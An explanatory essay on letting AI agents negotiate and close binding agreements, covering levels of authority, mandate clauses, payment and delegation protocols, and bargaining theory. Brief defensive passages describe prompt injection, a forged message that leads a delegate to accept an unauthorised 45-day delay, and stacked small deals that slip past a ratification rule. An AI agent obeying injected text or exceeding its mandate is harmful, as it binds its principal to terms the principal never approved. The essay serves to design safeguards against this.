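# Giving AI agents standing authority to negotiate and close agreements

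## What it means to let an AI agent agree on someone's behalf

An AI agent is software that takes a goal in ordinary language and works towards it over many steps, which can include searching, writing messages, running other programs and, if its owner allows it, spending money. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues note in *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, that such agents can already shop and haggle, though imperfectly. A person who sends an agent into a negotiation can either have it bring back a proposal for approval or authorize it to close the deal itself, within limits set beforehand. People have long faced the same choice with brokers, lawyers and ambassadors.

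Suppose a bakery uses an AI agent to negotiate its weekly flour purchases from a mill. The bakery is the principal, meaning the person, company or state for whom the agent negotiates. The AI is called the agent whether or not it has the power to bind the bakery. If it has that power, the owner's instructions to it are called its mandate: flour only, at most forty sacks a week, at most £23 a sack, until the end of March.

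Suppose a wholesaler will always sell the bakery flour at £24. Then £24 is the bakery's reservation value, the worst terms it would still prefer to no agreement. The mandate's ceiling can be different, and here the owner has set it a pound lower, hoping for a better price. If the mill can always sell elsewhere for £20, any price between £20 and £24 leaves both sides better off, and the £4 difference is the surplus, the value that the agreement creates. The last term is the ratification rule, which the parties fix in advance and which determines how a negotiated agreement becomes binding. For example, the rule may require a yes-or-no vote in a parliament, or it may say that silence until a deadline counts as approval.

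### Five levels of authority

Between pure advice and full power to bind there are several stopping points.

| Level | What the delegate does | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advise | Suggests offers and replies | Negotiates and agrees | No agreement |
| 2. Negotiate and bring back a proposal | Bargains with the other side but commits to nothing | Accepts, refuses or sends the delegate back for better terms | No agreement |
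| 3. Agree subject to approval | Settles final terms with the other side | Says yes or no to those terms | No agreement |
| 4. Agree subject to a veto window | Settles final terms that take effect after a fixed period | May cancel before the period ends | The agreement binds at the deadline |
| 5. Agree and bind at once | Makes the agreement | Sets the mandate beforehand and reads the record afterwards | The agreement already binds |

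Levels 2 and 3 can feel the same to a busy owner, and the difference matters mainly to the mill. At level 2 the bakery may still ask for another pound off the price, whereas at level 3 negotiation is over and the deal needs only the bakery's approval.

The last column shows that up to level 3 there is no deal if the owner doesn't read the message, whereas from level 4 on the deal goes ahead anyway. Only levels 4 and 5 therefore count as standing authority, and only if the agent's power covers a whole class of agreements. An owner who tells an agent to buy one particular van today for no more than £9,000 has let it bind her, but only for that purchase.

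*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser scale of the same kind, comparing an adviser, a coach and a delegate in bargaining games. Authority is separate from ability, so a crude reordering script may sit at level 5 and a brilliant negotiator at level 1. One delegate can also hold different levels of authority for different decisions, such as binding the bakery to flour purchases but only advising on its lease. When a decision falls outside the mandate, or the mandate is unclear, the delegate refers it to a person, which is called escalation.

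### The case for speed

The economic argument for letting delegates bind the people they represent goes back to Ronald Coase, who in 1937 used the costs of dealing through a market, now called transaction costs, to explain how firms form. Shahidi and colleagues list these as the costs of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance, tasks that AI agents could do at very low marginal cost. They expect agents to replace some human intermediaries and to attempt deals that nobody would previously have found worth the expense. An agent is limited by computing power rather than time, so it can hold many negotiations at once and continue them for months. In the paper's example, an agent starts negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental.

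Seb Krier bases a political programme on this idea in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity. The essay is about externalities, the harms that people impose on others without compensating them, such as fumes and noise. Coase argued that if bargaining took little time or money, a polluter and a neighbour could reach a private settlement. Bargaining has never been that easy, so governments make blunt rules instead. Krier thinks personal agents could make private bargaining practical.

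The central example is a delivery truck entering a street. Because a child in the house has asthma, a resident's agent posts a high price for diesel vehicles to enter. The truck's agent compares the fee with the cost of a detour, then pays or drives round. If a neighbour goes into labour, everyone's agents drop the price to clear her way to hospital. Krier would treat London's low-traffic neighbourhoods the same way, so taxis, which the present rule shuts out, would pay a fee to cut through. Across a city, this comes to "a million micro-transactions in the background". Noise caps, kerb space and peak electricity rates would change with the bids, repricing a harm within seconds. Krier compares this with residents now waiting for a council vote five years away.

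None of this can happen at the first three levels. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency discusses the truck example in *Scaling Trust* (2026), its thesis for a research programme on agents that deal with one another, and observes that no one will draft a contract over £0.02 of pollution. Nor will anyone approve one. If reading the terms and tapping "yes" takes twenty seconds, and the person values their time at £15 an hour, each approval costs about 8p, four times the sum at stake, which more than wipes out the gain from the agreement. With standing authority, the person has to give their attention only once, when writing the mandate.

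But the comparison with the council proves less than Krier needs. The council takes five years because of the politics of getting thousands of people to live under one rule. Residents who approved a list of street prices every evening would still be almost five years faster than the council. Standing authority cuts the remaining time from a day to a second, which is worth most where deals are tiny and very numerous.

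Trials of the vision in Krier's essay are only beginning. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment, inspired partly by the essay, in which each person attending a village gathering has a personal agent. The agents meet in a shared digital plaza, where they propose dinners and negotiate community decisions. Easier bargaining does not automatically help everyone. Shahidi and colleagues point out that when agents make job applications almost effortless, employers are overwhelmed with them, and they leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

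### Rivals who cannot wait

A second argument for speed concerns a few very large agreements. It comes mostly from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to do researchers' work would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To show how this would affect decisions, they imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. But good decisions would still depend on human thinking and institutional schedules, which would not speed up with the technology. They suggest that a fairer comparison is a century of change at the usual pace in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a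 day.

Competition makes the delay dangerous. Forethought expects developers to race ahead as fast as they can unless they coordinate. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) therefore lists automated negotiation among the tools worth building early, because it could help laboratories and nations find alternatives to racing and commit to them. Rivals may therefore need agreements sooner than their institutions can approve them. Forethought does not go further and conclude that AI delegates should sign on the rivals' behalf.

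There are good reasons to hesitate before that step. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht argues that no large AI power has a meaningful incentive to advance a solution that the other major parties could accept. In terms of the bakery example, there may be no price between the two reservation values, in which case signing faster would not help. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves write that new treaties can take years to negotiate, and that superintelligence would not necessarily speed up the process much.

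However, incentives can shift suddenly, and speed would then matter a great deal. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026) argues that a crisis could open the way to serious international rules. Its proposal for acting quickly doesn't involve AI delegates. Governments and institutions would prepare "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks now, along with agreed red lines for unacceptable risks, and deploy them when the crisis comes. MacAskill (2026) proposes that the United States pause frontier development for a month and host a convention once AI development crosses a set point. Countries that verifiably paused too could send human delegates to draft treaties. So even someone who accepts the whole argument about a fast transition has at least two ways to let people decide what to agree to. Either could fail, because a prepared treaty may not fit the crisis that arrives, and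 a government may be unwilling to call a one-month pause.

### A delegate that comes back

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* also describes how automated negotiation might work, with a delegate that stops at level 2. The delegate begins by reading background documents and asking its principal about the points where the principal's wishes are least clear. It models the negotiation and chooses a strategy. Then it talks to the other side's delegate through a neutral mediator, a system run by a trusted third party. The mediator can hear private information from both sides without passing it on, and it searches for deals that everyone would think well of. The delegate then returns to its principal with a proposal and an analysis of what it would take to get more.

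The delegate may also return earlier with further questions. In the sketch, it does so when the matter is important enough and it is not confident that it can predict the principal's view. This rule is sensible, but it has an obvious weakness because the delegate judges both conditions itself. A delegate that is wrongly confident about its principal's wishes will not ask. At level 2 the principal can still catch the mistake in the final proposal, but at level 5 the principal has no such chance.

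A companion sketch describes how delegates might learn what their principals want, either by interviewing them or, with consent, by inferring their principles from email, social media and browsing history. Forethought imagines that a person could have different delegates for different jobs, including short-lived ones created for a single task, and that a delegate could also act for a group.

The authors write that "the kind of security needed for high-stakes applications isn't possible today," and that nobody has solved the problem of aligning a system with a principal's deeper interests, as opposed to pleasing the principal in the moment. They suggest starting with low-stakes uses that don't need the same security, such as setting the office thermostat or choosing topics for a meeting. The overview of the same series, *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, promises that automated negotiation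 will discover complicated bargains "in minutes". A person could still approve the result, because much of the gain in speed comes from the search for a deal, which needs no power to bind anyone.

### Three positions

Some writers, most clearly Krier, want AI agents to have broad standing authority. People would set preferences and boundaries, and their agents would make binding agreements for them across much of ordinary life without consulting them on each deal. In Krier's essay, the law limits what agents can agree to, and the state's courts enforce their agreements. Democratic politics decides who starts with which rights, such as whether a street's residents start with a right to quiet or its visitors with a right to make noise. Krier considers some dangers, such as an easy recipe for a devastating pathogen, impossible to price and leaves the state to prohibit them. Adoption would start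 with thermostats and household chores and spread as trust grew, perhaps one day reaching disputes between states.

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme has a similar goal. It aims for infrastructure that lets agents enter contracts "securely, programmatically, at scale, and without intermediaries", and one of its tests of success is that the tools can handle major interactions without regular human intervention. Under the plan, an agent first turns its user's vague wishes into a formal policy on security and privacy. It then negotiates a shared policy with the other side, works out and runs a protocol that satisfies it, and gives the user a report they can check. The user is involved at the beginning and the end, with no separate approval step in between. ARIA acknowledges that these parts don't exist yet. Its open questions include whether two agents can safely talk in natural language at all,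 and how to stop a counterpart from manipulating an agent into giving up its user's goals. The public testing ground is due to open in early 2027, according to the programme page.

The opposing position is that a human must approve every agreement, which rules out anything above level 3. Forethought's negotiation sketch includes this requirement, but Forethought presents it as a near-term design and does not argue that delegates must never make binding agreements. ARIA reports a stricter view among some people in AI safety, who believe superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks and want AI systems that can advise but not execute anything. ARIA answers that agents are coming anyway and need secure infrastructure, but acknowledges that the two views may be compatible.

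The best practical reason for approval is that instructions leave things out. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two problems: people cannot state all their preferences completely or consistently, and agents misread what people do state. How much these problems matter depends on the transaction. Someone selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, which fit in a sentence, but a buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the light, the layout and dozens of other things, and may discover some of them only on seeing a house that lacks them. A person who looks at the actual proposal can notice what the instructions left out, though there is much less to notice when the agent is buying flour.

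The third position starts from that difference and limits authority by stakes and reversibility. Agents can make binding agreements immediately when a mistake would be small and easy to undo, and people approve the rest. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) provides a theoretical basis for this position. An agent needs near-perfect alignment with the principal's values to be trusted with every problem. But trusting a significantly misaligned agent can still be the best choice in a particular context, because the agent may be more accurate than the principal or may reach opportunities the principal could not. Krier's truck fees are an example of such an opportunity, since no resident would ever negotiate them by hand. Shahidi and colleagues apply the same idea to agent design, arguing that agents must learn when to act alone and when to defer.

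Forethought also advises starting with low stakes, and it makes an argument about reversibility. *AI Tools for Existential Security* warns that tools for making commitments could lead humanity to lock in choices before it is wise enough to choose well, or could start a race to extort others with credible threats. A bakery that overpays for flour can change its agent's mandate the next week, but two governments can't undo an irrevocable agreement their delegates made to divide up a new resource.

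This position is difficult to apply because someone has to decide beforehand which agreements are small, and many small agreements can add up to a large sum. If a delegate has a limit of 5p per agreement and spends the full amount a million times, it has spent £50,000.

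## What a standing mandate has to contain

The bakery's mandate fits on one line because buying flour is simple and a bad price does little harm. Larger agreements need more clauses. Suppose two AI developers, Alder and Birch, worry that competition is pushing them to release models before testing is finished. Each gives an AI delegate standing authority to agree to matched delays, in which both companies postpone a release by the same number of days. Both companies have already taken the advice on competition law that competitors would need before coordinating release dates. Alder's mandate looks like this, and Birch's is the same with the names swapped.

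| Clause | Alder's terms |
|---|---|
| Subject matter | Matched delays to the public release of a named new model, and nothing else |
| Counterparty | Birch |
| Reservation values | Private: the longest delay Alder would accept for each combination of other terms |
| Ratification rule | Up to 14 days binds at once; 15 to 30 days binds unless either board objects within 24 hours; anything longer needs both boards' approval |
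| Cumulative cap | 60 days of delay a year |
| Expiry | Three months after signature |
| Revocation | Alder's board or chief executive may cancel at any time |
| Escalation | Any term that is not on the standard form goes to a person |
| Records | A log of every offer, acceptance, refusal and objection |

Birch's delegate opens with an offer of 12 days. Alder's delegate accepts, and the agreement binds both companies within seconds. The delegates then agree on a second offer, of 21 days. Both boards receive notice, and the agreement takes effect a day later because neither objects. The running total is now 33 days. A third offer, of 40 days, needs the boards' approval and would bring the total to 73, which is over the cap. Whoever writes the mandate has to decide whether the cap limits only the delegate or the boards too. If it limits the boards too, they must vote to raise the cap as well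 as to accept the delay.

Nobody has written a standard for release delays, but two existing formats contain many of these clauses. One is the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, now at version 0.2, which Google announced in September 2025 to let agents buy things with verifiable permission from the buyer. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for open standards, as described in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. The alliance is using AP2 as one foundation for specifications on purchases by agents, in a working group whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa. That work is unfinished. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (September 2026), the alliance's chief executive was still calling on the industry to establish open standards.

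Under AP2, the buyer signs an open mandate, which sets limits on a purchase the agent has not yet found. The agent later signs a closed mandate for one specific purchase. In a sample on AP2's *Payment Mandate* page, the buyer allows a payment of up to $200 to one named shop within the hour, and the agent then signs a closed mandate for $199. Developers can add new kinds of limit if they specify the fields and how to check them, so a mandate could in principle limit days of delay instead of dollars.

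The other format is a delegation receipt, a signed statement of what an agent may do, recorded in a public log before the agent acts. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) describes it in an Internet-Draft, a working document circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The draft has no official standing and expires on 15 December 2026. Nelson is at Authproof, and the draft advertises a hosted service, so it is best read as a vendor's proposal.

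### Subject and counterparty

A mandate needs a subject clause to limit what the delegate can trade. Without one, the delegate might offer Birch a look at Alder's test results or a promise about prices to get a shorter delay. In Nelson's format, the mandate lists the permitted operations, and the checking software rejects all others. This list must not contain ordinary language. A separate list of prohibitions stays in force even if the company running the agent later changes the agent's instructions.

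That strictness is useful here because "release" might or might not cover early access for ten business customers. If Alder's delegate interprets it to include early access and Birch's does not, Alder holds its model back for 12 days while Birch's customers are already using Birch's model.

Without a counterparty clause, Alder could end up delaying its model under an agreement with a shell company that has no model to delay. If the clause names several rivals, the mandate also needs a limit on the total delay. Otherwise, adding two more rivals with 60 days each could commit Alder to 180 days. Dakota, a payments company, similarly lets customers add a payee to an agent's mandate only if the mandate has an overall ceiling, since each payee would otherwise add a new budget. Alder also has to check that Birch's delegate has its own authority to make the agreement, or Alder may be the only company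 bound by it.

### Why reservation values are hard to write down

The bakery's reservation value is one number, £24 a sack, but Alder's delegate has to negotiate several terms at once. Suppose it must settle the length of the delay (30 options, from 1 to 30 days), how much access outside testers get to both models (three options), whether early access for business customers stops too (two), and how much notice each company gives before releasing (four). That makes 720 possible packages.

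A mandate with a separate limit for each issue would be short but wrong, because the issues interact. Alder might accept a 12-day delay if testers get full access but only five days if they get none, since a delay without testing mostly loses it sales. The testers need a week to do anything useful, so their access adds nothing to a three-day delay. A flat limit of 12 days would let the delegate accept 12 days with no testing, while a flat limit of five would rule out the 12-day delay with full access that made the arrangement worth having.

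Researchers in automated negotiation have studied how to elicit such preferences from people. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) describes two well-established types of question. A value query asks for a package's worth to the principal as a number, and a comparison query asks whether one package is worth more than another. Many negotiation protocols require the numbers. In *Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences*, Erlich, Hazon and Kraus (2018) point out that rankings are easier to elicit, and they develop strategies for agents that have only a ranking, including agents that know nothing about the other side's ranking. A ranking is nearly enough for a mandate, provided that it includes "no agreement" as an item. Alder would accept every package ranked above "no agreement" and refuse every package ranked below it.

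At a minute each, Alder's board would need twelve hours to judge whether each of the 720 packages is better than no agreement. But suppose that whenever Alder would accept a delay, it would also accept any shorter one on the same terms. Then the board only has to find the longest acceptable delay for each of the 24 combinations of other terms. That takes five questions per combination if each question halves the remaining range, or 120 in total. Adding one more issue with four options would raise the total to 480.

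Hudson and Sandholm (2002), in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, found large savings of this kind in auctions where people bid on bundles of items and may have to value every bundle. When the auctioneer chose its questions selectively, the share of these values it needed shrank towards zero as the number of items grew. In one of their methods, bidders give rough answers and refine them only when it matters. Alder's board could likewise put its limit somewhere between 10 and 14 days and make it more precise only if Birch offers a number in that range, such as 12.

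This transfers only partly to standing authority. Hudson and Sandholm's auctioneer can go back to the bidders while the auction runs, whereas Alder's board wanted to answer everything beforehand. A rough answer is fine if the delegate rejects offers in the uncertain range or refers them to a person, though both options give up some of what the mandate was for. The answers may also be wrong, or the delegate may misread them.

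Writing a mandate is also harder than the task addressed in the negotiation literature. *Using utility graphs* aims for an outcome close to Pareto-efficient, where no alternative would make one side better off without making the other worse off. That aim can suit a delegate that only brings back proposals, but one that binds its principal also has to check that the package is better for the principal than no agreement, which Pareto efficiency doesn't guarantee.

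Some terms are missing from the 720 because nobody thought of them. For example, Birch's delegate might propose that the delay end early if a third developer releases first, which Alder's board has never put a value on. AP2 has a sensible rule for a related case. If the checking software doesn't recognise a type of limit, it must treat the limit as broken. Alder can apply the same rule to terms, so that no unlisted term binds it without a person's approval. But it will then have to wait for approval of the unusual bargains that negotiation software is supposed to be good at finding.

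Circumstances also change. If a third developer releases a comparable model in April, a 12-day delay may cost Alder many more customers than it expected in January. If Alder's own tests find a dangerous capability, Alder may want a longer delay than its delegate has authority to agree to. Obadia (2026), which sets out ARIA's programme, envisages agents "continuously aligning to our preferences", which would solve the problem if the delegate's updates were reliable. Until they are, a careful principal would let the delegate tighten its own limits but require a signature to loosen them.

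Nelson's receipts can carry fingerprints of the delegate's instructions, its tools and the model it runs on, so that a check fails if any of these has changed. The check doesn't cover changes in the market.

### Sixty days, twelve at a time

The cap limits how much delay many small agreements can add up to. Suppose the delegates start a new year and agree only to 12-day delays. The fifth agreement brings the total to the 60-day cap, and the sixth fails. Each of the first five took effect immediately, so neither board had a chance to object. The delegates have therefore agreed to 60 days of delay without asking either board, though a single 40-day delay would have needed approval from both.

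This may be what the boards intended if the five delays affect five different models, but if they all affect the same model, the delegates have avoided the ratification rule, perhaps without meaning to. Adding up successive delays to the same release before deciding which rule applies fixes this. The second 12-day delay then counts as 24 days and opens the objection window, and the third counts as 36 and needs approval.

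Other gaps are easy to miss.

- With a cap per calendar year, the delegates can agree five delays in December and five more in January, 120 days in a row. A cap on any 365-day period prevents that.
- Alder's mandate expires every three months. If each renewal sets the running total back to zero, the cap is really 240 days a year.
- Agreements in the objection window have to count from the moment the window opens. Suppose the total stands at 36 and a 21-day delay is waiting for the deadline. If the delegates agree another 12 days in the meantime, the total becomes 48, and then 69 when the longer delay takes effect.

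AP2 has fields that limit the amount of each payment, the total budget, and how often the agent can use the mandate. A total is harder to enforce than a limit on each payment because it requires a record of what the agent has already spent. Farigate, which sells software that checks AP2 mandates, says in its documentation that the product records the budget and frequency limits but leaves enforcing them to a later phase, so a customer could sign a mandate with a cap that isn't enforced.

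### Expiry and revocation

A standing mandate needs an expiry date. Without one, Alder's January judgement about Birch would still bind Alder two years later, perhaps after everyone who made it had left. AP2 recommends that a mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task. That rule suits buying a pair of shoes better than managing a relationship between rivals, where the task has no natural end, so three months is a compromise. Nelson's fingerprints can end a mandate sooner, because the principal has to authorize the delegate again when its underlying model is updated.

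Alder needs to be able to revoke the mandate if it learns that someone has been feeding its delegate false reports about Birch's plans. In Nelson's scheme, the checking software looks for a revocation first, and a principal can mark a receipt as unusable whenever that check isn't possible. The AAP draft, published through the IETF (2026), combines short-lived permissions with revocation that has to reach every participating organisation within a bounded time. The length of that time matters because delegates can conclude a deal in a second. If news of Alder's revocation takes ten minutes to reach Birch, the delegates have time to agree to all five 12-day delays.

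BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a competing format from a banking standards body, criticises AP2 for having no way to revoke authority while an agent is running. The criticism uses names from an older version of AP2, but version 0.2 only partly fixes the problem. Under version 0.2, the shopping agent should give the buyer a way to manage active mandates, so the buyer may have to revoke a mandate through the same software they no longer trust.

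The clause should also say what happens to agreements in progress. Cancelling the mandate should count as an objection to any agreement still in the 24-hour window, but delays already in force should continue.

### Silence and referral

If the companies leave out the ratification rule, each may assume its own. Both could then act in good faith, yet Alder takes silence after 24 hours as consent to the 21-day delay and holds its model back, while Birch takes silence as refusal and releases its model.

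The boards also have to agree when the 24 hours begin. Nelson's draft takes the time from an independent timestamp service, not from the agent's own clock, which a faulty or dishonest agent could change. The boards also need a rule about who can object. If an objection requires a majority vote, a company notified on a Friday evening will probably be bound before its directors can meet. Letting any director object alone would make the window more effective, but it would also let one director block every agreement of medium length.

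Escalation covers what the thresholds leave out. Without it, a delegate has to guess or give up whenever an offer doesn't fit the form. In Forethought's sketch, the delegate decides when to ask. AP2 lets others decide too. For example, a merchant that can't tell whether a purchase fits the buyer's limits can return an error that brings the buyer back to approve it in person. In Nelson's draft, a person can use a "micro-receipt" to permit one action outside the original scope. For the 40-day offer, the micro-receipt would be the boards' signed approval, attached to the mandate and logged before the delay takes effect.

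### Records

Without records, nobody can work out the running total, and after a dispute each company has only its own version of events. In Nelson's log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering or removing an old entry visibly breaks the chain. The chain doesn't stop someone from cutting off the most recent entries, or from showing one log to Alder and another to Birch. To guard against both, Nelson recommends storing copies in an independently monitored log.

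The record should also include refused requests. Nelson argues that an agent under an attacker's influence will make unusual requests at the edges of its scope, so the pattern of refusals gives early warning. If Alder's delegate tried nine times in a week to agree to 31 days, the board would want to know, even though every attempt failed.

The current version of AP2 does leave evidence for disputes, though BIAN says it leaves none. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires a signed receipt for every acceptance or refusal, and the mandates and receipts together can show what the buyer and each of the other parties saw. But BIAN is right that they don't show why the agent chose a deal, and AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep them.

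### Limits the delegate cannot change

A limit that exists only in the delegate's instructions protects Alder only as long as the delegate follows them. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that preventing prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that the agent reads, is infeasible. It therefore treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker, and version 0.2 requires all checks to run in deterministic code, meaning ordinary software with fixed rules. The merchant checks the purchase against the buyer's limits, and the buyer's wallet provider checks the payment against them before releasing anything to pay with.

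Alder and Birch could each run a small program of this kind, called a gate. People at both companies first sign a framework agreement, which says that no delay is binding until both gates have signed it. Each agreement after that goes through the same steps.

1. The delegates bargain in whatever way they like and enter the result in a standard form.
2. Each delegate sends the form to its own company's gate. The delegate has no access to the gate's signing key.
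3. The gate checks that the mandate is genuine, unexpired and unrevoked, that the counterparty is on the list, that the form has no extra terms, and that the delay fits under the cap.
4. It signs a delay of up to 14 days immediately. For 15 to 30 days it notifies both boards and signs after 24 hours if nobody has objected. For anything longer it waits for the boards' signatures.
5. The agreement takes effect when both gates' signatures are in the log.

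Suppose Alder's delegate receives a forged message saying that the board has raised its limit to 90 days. The delegate believes it and accepts a 45-day delay. Because 45 is above 30, Alder's gate checks the form for the board's signature, doesn't find it, and doesn't sign. The gate checks only the form, so it doesn't matter how convincing the forgery was.

A gate can still fail if the form has a free-text box, because "12 days, renewing automatically" passes as 12 days. People can also enter the wrong limits. AP2's *Payment Mandate* page defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example, which presumably means about a hundred dollars but is about one dollar by that definition. It also matters where the checks run. AP2 forbids a shopping agent to use one mandate for overlapping purchases, but it treats that agent as a possible attacker and doesn't require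 wallet providers to reject the duplicates. Nelson's draft makes the agent responsible for running the checks, so whoever deploys the agent has to keep the checking code where the language model can't alter or skip it.

The gate gives no protection against bad agreements within the limits. A deceived delegate could agree to five worthless 12-day delays, and both gates would sign them all. According to AP2's documentation, its checks limit the damage from a bad choice but don't prevent one. Alder's limit is 60 days of delay a year, and the board should pick a cap that it could bear to lose entirely.

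### What a signature proves

A valid digital signature shows that someone with a particular secret key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. On a mandate, that is good evidence that the principal gave permission. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says fraud investigators and regulators will ask what the user authorized, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. Signed mandates and receipts can show all of this, but not whether 12 days was a good trade for a week of outside testing.

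The evidence that a buyer gave permission depends on whose key signed the mandate. AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, the buyer signs with a credential they hold. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after the buyer consents on screen, so the signature proves that the company vouches for the consent. Nelson accepts only the person's own key for the original mandate, because the conduct of the company running the agent may later be in question.

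The signer must also have understood the text, which the agent drafts under AP2. The agent works out what the buyer wants, turns it into limits and submits them for signature. As safeguards, AP2 requires the agent to tell the buyer how it has interpreted the request, and requires the screen on which the buyer reads and signs the limits to run without a language model, so that the agent can't show one text and obtain a signature on another. Nelson suggests a trial run in which the agent attempts the task without access to anything real. The software then lists what the agent tried to use, and the person approves or strikes out each item. Alder's directors could do something similar by running last year's offers through the draft mandate to see which ones the agent would have accepted.

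## What bargaining theory says about delegates, limits and approval

A mandate limits the harm a delegate can do to its principal, and it also affects what the other side will ask for. The mill gains nothing by holding out for £23.50 a sack if it knows that the bakery's delegate cannot go above £23. But if it knows that the owner can raise the limit with one tap, holding out may get it a higher price. Economists have studied such effects since the 1950s, mostly in human agents, and much of their reasoning also applies to software.

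### A limit as a source of strength

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) considers a buyer who values a house at $20,000. If the seller would accept much less, both prefer a range of prices to no sale. Because both know this, each can expect the other to give way, and the facts alone don't determine the price. The buyer can settle it by becoming unable to pay more than $16,000 and letting the seller see this. One way is to send an agent whose board of directors has authorized $16,000 but "not a cent more" and cannot meet again for several months. The seller can then either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

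This works only if the seller can see the limit and nobody can change it before the deal closes, but ordinary safeguards allow such changes. Suppose the bakery's delegate shows the mill a ceiling of £21 a sack. The mill replies that it wants £22 and asks the delegate to refer the offer to the owner. Flour is worth £24 a sack to her, so she accepts. The escalation clause, which protects her against a confused delegate, has cost her £1 a sack.

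Schelling noticed a similar weakness in the commitment of a buyer who bets a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller can find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. The bet has moved the negotiation to the third party, which helps the buyer only if that person is harder to reach than he is or has less reason to give in. By the same logic, an owner who never reads an agent's referrals about price may get a better price than one who answers them within a minute.

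A principal can keep much of a mandate's safety and bargaining strength by making it easy to tighten and slow to loosen. The bakery's owner could cancel the mandate or lower its ceiling at any time, but she would have to wait a week to raise it. The wait has to cover new mandates too, because otherwise she could cancel the old one and immediately sign a looser one, and the mill would know it.

Hard limits can also destroy deals. If the bakery fixes its ceiling at £21 and the mill has already fixed its floor at £22, their delegates can't agree on a price, even though any price between £20 and £24 would suit both principals. Schelling describes two people bargaining by post who each sign a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives. Fast messages don't prevent this deadlock if both delegates start with locked limits.

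Bargainers can still agree at once when both sides try to commit. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* models this case, with backing down being costly, and finds immediate agreement when the bargainers are familiar with each other. As the cost of backing down becomes very high, the model predicts a single division of the surplus.

A delegate that works for many principals has a further advantage. Schelling observes that a union that also bargains with other plants can stake its reputation on one negotiation, because a concession to one employer would weaken it against the rest. If 300 bakeries used the same delegate and every mill could see its deals, conceding an extra pound to one mill would in effect mean conceding it for all 300 bakeries, so the delegate's refusal would be more credible.

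### A board that is hard to please

The political scientist Robert Putnam extended this reasoning to agreements that someone at home has to ratify. In what Putnam called a two-level game, negotiators bargain with each other at one table and with their own parliaments, parties or members at another. The ratifiers on both sides have to accept the agreement. If one side's ratifiers would accept a wider range of agreements, a deal is more likely, but the other side can push that side's negotiator further.

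Suppose Birch's testing is behind schedule, so Birch wants a long matched delay and Alder wants a short one. Birch needs at least 10 days, and Alder's negotiators would accept up to 25. If the negotiators can bind Alder themselves, the two sides could agree on anything from 10 to 25 days. If Alder's board has to approve the deal and would reject anything over 15 days, the range shrinks to between 10 and 15, which suits Alder. If the board would reject anything over 8 days, no deal is possible.

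Negotiators openly use the need for approval as an argument. In Putnam's account of the Panama Canal talks, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. A principal that removes the approval step gives up this argument. If Alder replaces the board's vote with a mandate of up to 25 days and Birch finds out, Birch can ask for the full 25 days.

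Alder can recover the advantage by setting the mandate at 15 days, provided Birch believes the limit is real. Requiring approval strengthens a side's position only when the approver is harder to please than the negotiator. If a mill knows what flour is worth to the bakery's owner, it also knows that she will approve £23.90, so reserving final approval for herself does not get her a lower price.

Requiring approval can also weaken a negotiator's position, because a negotiator whose board may refuse cannot promise that a deal will go through. Putnam distinguished this from cheating, since the negotiator may sincerely want the deal and still fail to deliver it. A counterpart who fears such a failure may offer less or not negotiate seriously. Trade legislation has addressed the problem by committing lawmakers in advance to a yes-or-no vote. Standing authority removes it for every deal inside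 the mandate.

Instructions written in advance can rule out deals that a board would have approved. Putnam gives an example in percentages, which can be restated as a board of 20 directors choosing between packages A and B.

- Nine directors prefer A to no agreement, and no agreement to B.
- Nine prefer B to no agreement, and no agreement to A.
- Two prefer B to A, and A to no agreement.

Either package would win a yes-or-no vote by 11 to 9. But if the directors vote on which of the two to write into the mandate, B wins by 11 to 9 and the mandate excludes A. If Birch will accept only A, the delegate must then turn down a deal that most of the board would have approved. The directors can avoid this by voting on each package against no agreement and authorizing every package that passes.

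### Mandates the other side can see

Schelling's buyer chose an agent's instructions for their effect on the seller. Economists call this strategic delegation and usually model it with contracts that set what each delegate earns from each outcome. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1990) showed in *Observable Contracts* that when everybody can read these contracts, any Pareto-efficient outcome can become the game's only equilibrium. An equilibrium here is a set of plans that nobody gains by abandoning at any stage.

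An AI delegate isn't paid, so its mandate has to commit it in the way a contract would commit a paid delegate. Suppose Alder and Birch would each most like to release while the other waits, but both prefer waiting together to releasing together. Without any commitment, each releases. Now suppose each company publishes an instruction that its delegate cannot depart from: wait if the other delegate has the same instruction, and release otherwise. Neither company gains by switching to "always release", because the other delegate would then release too.

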